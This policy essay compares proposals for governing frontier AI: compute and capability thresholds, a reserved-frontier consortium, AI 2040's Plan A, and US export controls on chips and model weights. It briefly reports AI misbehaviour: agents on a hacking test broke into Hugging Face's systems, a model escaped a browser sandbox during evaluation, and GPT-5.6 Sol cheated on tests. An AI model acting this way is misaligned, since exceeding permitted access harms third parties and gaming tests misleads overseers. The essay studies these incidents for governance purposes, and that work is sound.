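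On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the threshold. By then, in expert assessments, the model had broken out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the host computer, and had combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control. OpenAI based its conclusion on these assessments and on automated tests.

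This is fairly strong evidence that a capability threshold can work. A successful break-in is a single event that experts can reproduce, so disputes about scoring matter less. AI research has no such event, and a model may write good code and run competent experiments for months before anyone knows whether it has sped up the field. Hacking, and perhaps pathogen design, would therefore suit a capability threshold better than AI research, the ability Forethought most wants to reserve.

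The 25 days between the two announcements also show why the burden of proof matters. A treaty that reserved every model whose developer couldn't rule out the ability would have reserved Astra from 7 August, while one that required proof of the ability would have left it open until September. The stricter rule is better for an ability that could cause a catastrophe. But developers can rule out less as models improve, so applying the stricter rule to several abilities at once could soon reserve most leading models.

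### Before or after training

The most serious problem with a capability threshold is that inspectors can measure what a model can do only once it exists, when someone could already steal its weights.

Testing a model can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as one reason for stronger safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and later reported that it had held back one large reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Keeping a dangerous model from the public would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during testing.

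Forethought suggests testing at regular intervals throughout training, or placing the project's own supervisors inside the company. It considers this feasible because few developers can afford runs above the threshold. But frequent tests would slow a run considerably. Suppose a cluster performs 10^25 FLOP a day, so that a run of 10^27 FLOP takes 100 days. If examiners test the model every time its training compute has grown by a quarter, they need about ten tests between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. If a thorough test takes three weeks and training continues in the meantime, a test begun at 8 × 10^26 FLOP would end after the run does, because only 20 days of training remain at that point. Pausing training for every test would add about 30 weeks to a 14-week run.

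A partly trained model is also hard to test. Before post-training it mostly continues text, so the examiners would have to post-train a copy to see what it could do as a researcher. Post-training can add a great deal of ability for little computation, and the developer might later do it better than the examiners had, so they would have to test the finished model too. Customers could add more ability by fine-tuning, which Forethought lists among the main risks of its approach.

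Inspectors could instead check what goes into training. They might forbid practice on AI research tasks, much as Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people out of its training data. Inspectors can do this check before the training run, but it probably wouldn't work for AI research, which consists largely of skills that any commercially useful model learns, such as programming, mathematics and the analysis of experiments. AI 2040's Plan A instead restricts which models people may use in AI research.

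Forethought's two notes also differ on what a developer must avoid. One reserves training that aims to automate AI research, while the other, a draft treaty, forbids giving a model that ability. A company might train a model only to sell programming help, but the model may well turn out to be good at AI research. Only the draft treaty's rule would catch this, and it would do so only after training.

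Forethought compares its rule to the law on financial fraud, which works although no statute lists every kind of fraud. The penalties would be severe, a company would find it hard to escape oversight, and it could still earn plenty from permitted models. The comparison is a good reply to the demand for a perfect definition, since courts routinely apply vague words. It is weaker on timing. A court can usually order compensation for a fraud years later, but a ruling that a model was over the line is no use if people have already copied the model. A developer might also cross the line without knowing it, whereas most people who commit fraud know that they are deceiving someone.

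The draft doesn't specify what happens to a finished model that turns out to be reserved. If the developer had to delete a model that cost more than a billion dollars to train, it would have a strong reason to hide the model's abilities. If the project paid the developer more than the model cost, companies would build forbidden models to sell to the project. A price slightly below cost would weaken both incentives.

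### Who decides: the OpenAI and Microsoft clause

Microsoft and OpenAI have already made valuable rights depend on a capability. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare it prematurely.

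The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly added a requirement that the systems be able to earn OpenAI's earliest investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, about $100 billion, according to The Decoder, citing The Information. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but they depend on prices and competitors, so a brilliant model that OpenAI gave away would fail the test. Because the clause referred to the ability to earn the money, someone might still have had to forecast the profits.

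In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Under the terms published by OpenAI (2025), much less depended on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would continue its payments to Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

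The agreement of April 2026 removed that last condition. The payments now run through 2030, up to a total cap, and are, in OpenAI's words, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers that the clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same. The two companies had replaced a definition with a profit figure, then with a panel, and finally with a fixed end date.

They may have had other reasons, since the same agreement ended Microsoft's exclusive licence and let OpenAI sell through other cloud companies. There is no public sign that the panel ever had to rule on anything, so the episode isn't evidence that expert panels fail. But it suggests that parties with a lot of money at stake prefer a date to an expert's finding when either would work. A treaty on dangerous AI can't simply use a date, because nobody knows when the danger will arrive.

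Under the clause, OpenAI's panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so the company could avoid a ruling by not declaring it. Forethought's one sentence about an expert committee doesn't specify who could bring a case, who would appoint the members, or what happens if they disagree. Appointments aren't on Forethought's list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably make them alone. A better committee would have members chosen by several governments and could open cases itself. If the committee missed a deadline, the model would stay off the market until it ruled.

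The committee would also need its own right to see the model. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Compute as a first filter

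Heim and Koessler address these difficulties by using compute only as an initial filter and basing the developer's obligations on a closer examination of the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar regime, in which developers report runs above 10^26 FLOP and independent bodies test the models for dangerous abilities. The Centre for Future Generations also combines a compute threshold with abilities such as self-replication, and would let experts turn those abilities into numerical tests where possible.

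The OpenAI and Microsoft contract also used both a compute limit and a test of what the model can do. Under the October 2025 terms, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, compute thresholds would apply to the models. Engineers can check such a limit while planning a training run, without waiting for a panel's judgment.

Forethought's draft has the same structure, but its filter is too high. The threshold for a filter can be much lower than for a prohibition, because a developer caught by mistake only has to undergo an examination. At 10^27 FLOP, the examiners would have had no publicly known model to examine. At 10^26, Epoch AI's projections imply roughly one new model a week between 2027 and 2030. A well-staffed agency could probably manage that if most examinations were short. At 10^25, there would be far more models, and many would get only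 a superficial check.

Like any compute limit, the filter's threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. Each time it falls, more models have to be examined, but any weather models among them can still go ahead, which they couldn't under MAGIC.

A low filter would give the examiners a great deal of power over outside developers. Under Forethought's draft, the project itself would approve and inspect these developers' runs, while also selling AI and employing AI companies as contractors. It would see its competitors' plans and could delay their models. Before it licenses anyone else, the project needs to separate the regulator from the laboratory, as the framework convention of Cass-Beggs and colleagues does.

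## AI 2040's Plan A: limits on the pace and kind of AI research

Under Plan A, companies build frontier AI and states set the pace, whereas Forethought's project would build frontier AI itself and also license its competitors. Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing each other. The deal delays superintelligence until 2040, whereas without it companies would have fully automated AI research in 2030.

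The six authors call the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Five of them put its chance of happening between 3% and 15%, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the political cooperation the plan needs to a fairy tale. But some of the plan's limits would also work in a smaller agreement, and the authors have since adapted them for the United States alone.

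### Who may train

The Consortium in Plan A is a group of states that most of the world has joined by the end of 2029. It has no single global regulator, and each state regulates its own companies, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the frontier, so the plan doesn't reserve frontier work for one laboratory. It forbids secret frontier training and a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems automate AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one.

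Under Plan A, a company that trains frontier models has to publish the models' designs and its training methods and alignment techniques. Data centres that serve customers stay private. Unlike an exclusive right for a consortium, Plan A leaves frontier work open to any company that works in public and keeps to the permitted pace. A treaty could combine the two by reserving frontier work for one laboratory and applying Plan A's rules to everyone else.

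The Consortium counts chips to find out who could train a large model. In Hamamoto's account, companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, states have accounted for the chips of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI compute, a threshold of about 2,800 H100-equivalents worth some $18 million. Each side is then confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

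If 2,800 chips are 0.001% of the world's total, that total is 280 million, and the missing 1% is 2.8 million. At 40% of their rated speed, 2.8 million H100s would take about ten days to perform 10^27 FLOP, the most that *A Narrow Path* allows for a training run. Many of the missing chips would be scattered or worn out, so a real hidden project would be much slower. Even so, Plan A can't prevent every run of that size. It relies on hidden projects staying well behind the public frontier. Plan A examines a covert Chinese programme built under a hydroelectric dam and, as *What Plan A Cannot Verify* notes, shows why it would probably fail.

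### From pause to halt

| Period in the scenario | Limit on training | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | No new training runs | Use of existing models |
| 2030 to 2035 | Public training, up to roughly the level of top human experts | Private use of models |
| 2035 to 2040 | No further increase in ability | Use of expert-level models and work on alignment |
| From 2040 | Gradually looser limits, towards superintelligence | AI systems take over more institutions |

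The first limit is the simplest to check. Each side installs devices in the other's data centres to verify that no new training is happening, so nobody has to estimate the size of a training run. The devices would still have to detect reinforcement learning, which resembles serving customers because the model spends much of its time producing answers.

From 2030, Plan A caps AI capabilities at the level of "top human experts", which is a loose limit because AI advances unevenly across fields. In the scenario, the halt comes in 2035, when AI equals or surpasses the best people in every field. By the time AI matched experts in its weakest field, it could be far better than them at hacking, where GPT-6 Astra has already met OpenAI's Critical threshold. A treaty that used this cap should name the dangerous fields and require a halt as soon as AI reaches expert level in any of them.

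The dates are details of the scenario. Plan A's principle is to slow down whenever that is necessary for high confidence in safety, so if alignment took until 2050, the halt should presumably last until then. During the halt, AI systems of different origins monitor one another while teams of testers try to break the arrangement. When scaling resumes, people hand over so much to AI systems that they eventually couldn't shut them all down. A mistake about safety in 2040 would therefore be much harder to correct than one in 2030.

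### Why progress should come from larger runs

The Consortium steers companies towards using more compute instead of finding better methods, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm.

This also keeps a compute limit effective for longer. Suppose the best model of 2035 is a hundredfold advance on the best model of 2030. If the whole advance came from larger training runs, secretly copying the model would take a hundred times as much training compute as in 2030. If it came from better methods, which Plan A requires companies to publish, the hardware of 2030 would be enough.

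If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, in line with several estimates, a model that took 10^27 FLOP to train in 2030 would take 1.7 × 10^22 in 2040. Sixteen H100s could do that in a month. If methods improved by 20% a year instead, the model would take 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2040, and the same sixteen chips would need about 800 years.

Nobody knows whether the Consortium could slow progress in methods that much. Plan A predicts that companies will look less hard for new algorithms once they have to publish them, because they could no longer keep a discovery to themselves and profit from it. A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement replied that researchers have given away most of the important advances, including Google's paper on the transformer. Both arguments have merit. Publication would weaken the commercial motive, but it would also give every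 researcher the latest results to build on.

Another drawback is that the plan leaves companies with many more chips, which they could quickly turn to automated AI research if the deal broke down. The researcher Tom Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder" for this reason. Because progress under the plan comes from compute, companies keep building data centres, and in the scenario the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, about two hundred times as many as in 2029. Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, discusses this drawback in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*.

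Plan A has a partial answer, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Under this arrangement, China builds new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds them in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each power could seize the other's machines or force their owner to destroy them. This might remove much of the danger, provided the host countries and both armies acted as expected in a crisis.

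Larsen accepts that a version of the plan that limited compute instead of algorithms would answer Davidson's criticism and be easier to enforce. One participant in the discussion, who had worked on the scenario, thinks that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years on their own. But algorithms would keep improving, so the compute limit would have to keep falling, as MIRI's does. Plan A is better if the deal lasts and the Consortium can slow algorithmic progress, but a plan with fewer chips would be safer if either is doubtful.

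### Shares of compute and the nine-month rule

In August 2026, four of the AI 2040 authors and a colleague proposed ways for the United States to slow its own companies before any international deal (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). They call the ideas tentative, and consider them promising for an international agreement too. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.

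The next option sets minimum shares of compute for particular uses. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety work whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training better models. Auditors would check whether the company had published the work, without having to decide whether it was really safety work, because a company has little reason to spend that compute on a commercial breakthrough that its competitors will read about.

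Capping research at a share of a company's computing capacity limits how much of any growth can go into research, but it doesn't limit the total. If the company's capacity doubled every year, the free 5% would after four years equal 80% of its original capacity. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose that the government measure the models' abilities and adjust the shares.

AI 2040's alternative to shares is a rule on which models may help with AI research. A company would have to wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finished training before using it for this research. Suppose researchers with a new model need three months to develop and train its successor. Without the rule, they could go through twelve generations in three years. With it, each generation would take twelve months, including the nine-month wait, so there would be three. The delay also gives people time to find out whether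 a model is trustworthy before it helps develop the next one.

An inspector can check when a model was finished much more easily than what it can do, and the rule needs no limit in FLOP. But it must define "finished". If any further training restarted the nine months, a company that repaired a security flaw in an old model would have to stop using it for research. But if it never did, the company could train the old model on a newer one's answers and still count it as old. A sensible compromise would allow small repairs but restart the nine months whenever the model learned from a newer one. The rule would also have to cover models rented from competitors, or two companies could do their research with each other's latest models.

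Lifland and colleagues think independent assessors should ideally enforce a cap on risk. A company would then get credit for using a less efficient but safer algorithm. Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month, which is far too high for a long delay because a company that stayed just below it for five years would have about a 45% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. They acknowledge that risk estimates are subjective, which makes the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

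IFP, an American think tank, proposes that governments specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would get incentives to shift resources to applications or safety work. This is much milder than an exclusive right, but it requires the same list of dangerous activities.

### What counts as capabilities research

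Any rule about shares of compute requires someone to determine what the chips were doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its workloads, sort them into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would then check the totals.

Compute counts as "capabilities" compute if it has any positive effect on what models can do, even if the work also makes them safer. The central cases are experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company for any of these purposes. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company under no restriction, 66% of compute goes to capabilities, including 2 percentage points for customer conversations that the company later uses in training. In their example of a company that has slowed down, the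 company uses 20% of its compute for capabilities and 51% for serving customers.

Suppose a company wants to stop its programming model from cheating on tests, which GPT-5.6 Sol did when METR examined it. Researchers have the model attempt thousands of tasks, mark the attempts in which it cheats, and train a small detector on the results. They then use the detector to remove cheating from the next model's training data. Over two weeks, the project uses 400,000 of the company's 10 million chip-hours.

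This project is capabilities research under Dean and Larsen's test, though the company would probably call it safety work. Its last step is filtering data to train a model that will probably program better, and the earlier steps count too because they served that purpose. If the limit were 20% and the company had already used 18%, the project's 4% would put it over the limit.

If the researchers use the detector only to watch customers' AI agents for misuse, it belongs with the safeguards, and none of the 400,000 hours count as capabilities research. The first steps are the same in both cases, so the right category depends on what the company does with the detector, possibly months after it has published its figures. Auditors would have to follow results into later training runs and correct the old totals.

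Dean and Larsen's wording also varies. Their main test counts any positive effect on capabilities, but they define other research as having "minimal" effects, so a detector that taught the company a little about training could be classified either way. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but think the exact wording matters little as long as nobody can use the exempt compute for large gains. That is reasonable for a limit on shares, where a disputed project moves the total by a few percentage points, but much less so for an exclusive right, where the same dispute would decide whether an outside developer had broken the law.

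To discourage false labels, the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a share m of that compute is mislabelled, the chance that at least one mislabelled project appears among the 30 is about

1 − (1 − m)^30.

This is 96% for m = 10% and 26% for m = 1%. Splitting the work into smaller projects doesn't help the company, because only the total share matters. But readers still have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description. Dean and Larsen think that a determined company could defeat the basic method, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, a company that reported 20% could be using 26%.

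### An efficient algorithm that nobody foresaw

The critic who mentioned the transformer thinks Plan A focuses too much on giant data centres. The critic argues that as long as researchers can communicate freely, one of them will probably publish an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. The critic would restrict advanced results to people with security clearances, make spreading them a serious crime, and station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories.

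One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' safety cases, and that restricting speech is generally bad. The author was open to stricter rules if there were enough political will and a way to limit the harm. Another participant pointed out that if two governments shared secrets, both would know the algorithm and either could run it without telling the other. The critic agreed that this would probably still end in extinction but thought any delay would be worthwhile.

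A defender of the plan in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden design improvements that work with far less than frontier compute have been rare, and would worry more if the plan increased the effort to find them. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support the claim that such improvements are rare, since most of the gain they measured depended on scale. But Plan A would increase some of the effort to find them, because dozens of companies would share their methods and have far more chips for experiments.

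A rare event also becomes more likely over a long delay. If the chance of such a discovery were 3% a year, it would be about 26% over ten years. A discovery in 2034 would be far more dangerous than one today, because its finder could use it on any of the extra hardware that regulators failed to control. This objection is a good reason to keep chip production well below the scenario's figures, though it doesn't defeat the plan.

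### Evidence that officials explain away

*What Plan A Cannot Verify* praises the plan for not assuming good faith. The author's objection, stated briefly in *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, is that even if clear evidence of danger appears, the people in charge may explain it away.

Plan A relies on publication to prevent a government from ignoring warning signs. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes openness as the regime's main mechanism for deciding its rules. If one government did ignore a warning sign, rival companies, outside scientists and other governments would have the same evidence and could object.

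That should work when only one country is careless, but less well when they all benefit from ignoring warning signs. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and every American adult receives a $45,000 dividend funded by fees on computing and robots. A regulator who tried to halt training over an ambiguous result would threaten everyone's income. An automatic halt after certain test results, lifted only if governments agree, would be safer than leaving governments to decide whether to stop.

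### Owners of ordinary computers

Rules about chips can also affect people who have no interest in frontier AI. Kokotajlo says Plan A's rules are mostly about giant clusters, and the first declarations support this. A company with 2,800 H100-equivalents has 175 times the computing power that MIRI would let anyone operate without supervision. Most universities, hospitals and design studios would have far fewer than 2,800.

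The plan becomes more intrusive later. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a regime that moves every existing chip into licensed and audited data centres. A university with a single eight-chip server would have to give it up and rent time elsewhere. A treaty would also have to specify whether a gaming card that can run a language model counts as an AI chip.

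Even the declaration threshold would be hard to maintain. If it stayed at 0.001% of world compute, it would grow from 2,800 H100-equivalents in 2029 to 600,000 in 2034, enough to perform 10^27 FLOP in seven weeks. If it were a fixed number of chips, it would cover more and more ordinary firms as chip prices fell. A percentage threshold would burden small owners less, but it is safe only while frontier models need far more compute than anyone can own without registering.

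## US export controls on computers and model weights: limits set relative to what others have

Plan A's declaration threshold is a share of the world's AI compute, so it rises whenever anyone builds more chips. American export controls have worked similarly for decades. Companies need a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, and officials have often set the limits based on what foreign buyers could already get elsewhere. In January 2025 the government wrote such a comparison into a rule on AI models. A treaty could adapt the idea by keeping outside developers' models some distance behind the consortium's best.

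### Computers from 1996 to 2006

From 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to a group of countries that included China, Russia and India. The government measured speed in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) and set a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. It raised the civilian limit five times in six years.

| Announced or in force | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
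|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit doubled about every 15 months because business servers built from mass-market processors kept reaching it. An American licence requirement achieves little once a buyer can get an equally fast machine elsewhere. Officials set each limit as a fixed number but raised it as the market advanced. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, objected in 2002 that the case for the latest increase lacked a thorough analysis of national security.

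In 2006 the Commerce Department also changed the unit, from MTOPS to "weighted teraflops", because MTOPS had become a poor guide to how well newer machines with many processors did scientific work. The new unit counts trillions of operations per second on 64-bit numbers, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors (a design common in supercomputers) and by 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75, which allowed a machine without vector processors 2.5 × 10^12 operations per second. A single H100 exceeds that about tenfold. Converting the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS into weighted teraflops requires knowing a machine's design, so it is hard to tell how much the switch itself changed the limit. A treaty that lets an agency change the number should therefore also specify who may change the unit.

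### The model-weight rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, extended them to model weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model, one whose weights the developer hasn't published, trained with 10^26 operations or more. The requirement also covered models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. Officials would normally have refused licences for exports outside a group of 18 allies and partners.

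The bureau set the threshold at 10^26 based on what others already had. It reasoned that controlling the weights of smaller models would achieve nothing, because companies already stored them all over the world and foreign developers offered similar models. It expected the next generation, above 10^26, to make it significantly easier to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks.

Open-weight models were exempt, whatever their size. So were closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because nobody would bother to steal a model when a better one was free to download. Applying this second exemption takes three steps. Officials identify the most advanced published model, using a combination of widely used benchmarks. They or the exporter then estimate how many operations it takes to train an equally capable model. A closed model trained with fewer operations is exempt. If N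 is that estimate, the limit is in effect

L = max(10^26, N).

Suppose someone published a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to match. A company would then no longer need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. An article in the National Law Review describes the limit as floating upwards with published models. Under this formula, it could never fall below its starting point of 10^26, even if the best published model took only 5 × 10^25 operations to match.

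N is hard to determine because the number of operations needed depends on the developer's methods. DeepSeek-R1 was near the frontier but took only about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. If that figure counted as N, publishing R1 would have exempted no closed models. If N were the number a less efficient company would need, publishing R1 might have exempted several. The bureau also described the exemption more simply, as covering models "less powerful" than the best open-weight one. By that description, a closed model weaker than R1 would be exempt however much compute its developer had used. Comparing the models' abilities directly fits the bureau's reasoning better, since a thief cares about what a model can do rather than how much compute it took to train.

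The amount of work the rule controlled would have depended on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended in 2024 that the government monitor this lag. Epoch AI put it at about a year in 2024. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average at about three months. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so a one-year lag corresponds to a factor of five in compute, and a three-month lag to a factor of about 1.5. If the lag is three months and exemption depends on ability, a typical frontier model would have needed a licence for only about three months after its release.

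A company would still have needed a licence to send the newest closed models to most countries, so *The Open Weight Paradox* goes too far in arguing that the exemptions left the rule "largely symbolic". But very few models were above the limit. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* reports estimates that only two publicly available models exceeded it in April 2025.

### Further training of open-weight models

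The bureau also had to decide when a company that trains an open-weight model further has made a new model. It counted fine-tuning and other later training toward a model's total, but it exempted modified open-weight models if the added training was small enough. The allowance was 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of N, whichever was higher. (The National Law Review article gives the first figure as 2.5 × 10^25.)

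Suppose an open-weight model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and N is also 9 × 10^25, so a quarter of N is 2.25 × 10^25. If a company trains the model with another 1.5 × 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.05 × 10^26. This is over the main limit, but the model is exempt even if the company keeps the new weights private. If the company adds 3 × 10^25 operations instead, it needs a licence to export the new weights.

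This allowance is two hundred times the further training that the MIRI draft would allow. The difference makes sense because the bureau wanted to stop the spread of frontier models, while MIRI wants to stop people from substantially improving any existing model. But the allowance resets each time somebody publishes the result, so several companies could take turns adding 2 × 10^25 operations and publishing the weights without ever needing a licence.

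### Chip quotas a year behind the frontier

The same rule limited how much computing power approved data-centre companies could install in countries outside the allied group. The bureau aimed to keep each company's permitted cluster about twelve months, or one generation, behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. It measured chips by "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip therefore gets the same rating whether it does a given number of 16-bit operations per second or twice as many 8-bit ones.

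Each company's quota in each country would have risen from the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. The bureau published the schedule in advance so companies could plan, but this meant the limits were set relative to a forecast of how fast frontier clusters would grow. If the clusters grew faster than forecast, the companies would fall more than a year behind, and if growth slowed, they would catch up.

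None of this took effect, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it was rescinding the rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). A senior official told enforcement staff not to apply it, and a formal notice and a replacement were to follow, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). So there is no record of how officials would have estimated N, or of companies disputing the estimate.

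### Claude Fable 5: a line drawn by name

The government next tried to control frontier models in June 2026, this time without a threshold. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. A US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write attacks. This account comes from the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

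The line depended on the model's name and the user's nationality. Foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, could not use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 anywhere, even inside the United States. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes the company as saying that its other models were unaffected. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone for two weeks.

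On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It didn't cover Fable 5, even though Fable 5 is the same underlying model with more safeguards. By 1 July the department had lifted the controls on both, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

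Naming a model is quick, and nobody has to measure compute or run a benchmark to know whether a product is covered. But a rival's model with the same abilities stays legal, and so does a successor until the government writes another letter. Naming models also can't reserve work that nobody has done yet. A consortium's governing body might want the power to stop people using a particular model in an emergency while examiners study it, but it would still need a general rule about what outside developers may build.

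The letter also covered remote use, which the 2025 rule did not. That rule would have let foreigners keep using the most advanced American models over the internet, because it restricted only the transfer of the weights. The Commerce Department had taken the same view of remote access to software in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing in part that the department exceeded its legal authority. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could later publish general technical thresholds, from which other developers could tell whether their models are restricted.

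### A limit tied to the consortium's best model

For a reserved frontier, the simplest relative rule limits outside developers to a fixed fraction of the training compute of the consortium's best model:

L(t) = r × C(t)

where C(t) is the compute of that model at time t, L(t) is the outsiders' limit, and r is the fraction. Take r = 1/10 and a consortium that starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the Grok 4 run, and increases its compute fivefold a year. The last column multiplies the outsiders' limit by a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is near the low end of the estimates discussed earlier. It gives the compute an outsider would have needed with today's methods to build the same model.

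| | Consortium's best model | Outsiders' limit | Worth, in today's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| After 1 year | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^26 |
| After 2 years | 1.25 × 10^28 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^28 |

Every advance by the consortium raises the limit for everyone else. After two years, an outside developer could lawfully use more than 10^27 FLOP, the cap that *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would set for everyone. If methods also improve, the developer's model could match today's best consortium model after ten months. After two years, it could be equivalent to a model with more than twenty times as much compute.

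Suppose the consortium stops at 5 × 10^26, perhaps because its scientists have found something that frightens them, while the outsiders' limit stays at 5 × 10^25. If outsiders can find or copy improvements at threefold a year without the consortium's help, then after two years a run at their limit will achieve as much as a run of 4.5 × 10^26 would with today's methods. Soon afterwards, it will match the model at which the consortium stopped. Outsiders might progress more slowly if the consortium kept its methods secret, but a pause would still only delay them.

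To prevent this, the treaty has to reduce r during a pause, by the same factor each year as methods improve. To prevent the problem in the table, it can add a fixed ceiling F:

L(t) = min(r × C(t), F).

With F = 10^26, the outsiders' limit would double in about five months and then stay there. From then on, the ceiling alone would determine the limit, and drafters would again have to decide how high the ceiling should be and how fast it should fall.

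The formula also gives the consortium power over the limit on outsiders. It could hold them back by improving its methods instead of enlarging its runs, since its models would get better without raising C(t). Or a member government with a large AI industry could press the consortium to do one huge, wasteful run, which would raise the limit for that government's companies. An independent body should probably decide which of the consortium's models counts as the reference.

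### Compute, months or benchmark scores

A treaty could instead keep outsiders m months behind the consortium. Their limit would then be the compute that the consortium's best model had used m months earlier, L(t) = C(t − m). As long as that compute grows fivefold a year, this is equivalent to limiting outsiders to a fixed fraction of the consortium's current level, a fifth for a 12-month lag and a tenth for a 17-month lag.

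A twelve-month delay and a limit of one tenth have different effects when the growth of the consortium's compute changes. If the consortium stops for a year, developers held twelve months behind it would be allowed to use as much compute as it does by the end of that year, so the gap closes during a pause, when it is most needed. Under the other rule, they would still be limited to a tenth. But if the consortium slows to doubling its compute every year, a tenth becomes a gap of more than three years, which outside companies would find hard to accept. AI 2040's nine-month rule also uses a delay, but it restricts how companies use a finished model, so it doesn't let anyone train a larger one.

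A benchmark gap measures ability directly. For example, an outside model might have to score at least ten points below the consortium's best. Like other capability thresholds, this rule doesn't weaken as algorithms improve. But a ten-point gap may mean a much larger difference in reliability near the top of the scale. If the consortium scores 90% and an outsider 80%, the outsider fails twice as many tasks. If the scores are 99% and 89%, the outsider fails eleven times as many.

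| Gap | Outsiders' limit now | After the consortium has stopped for a year | Can developers check before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the compute | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes, if the consortium publishes its total |
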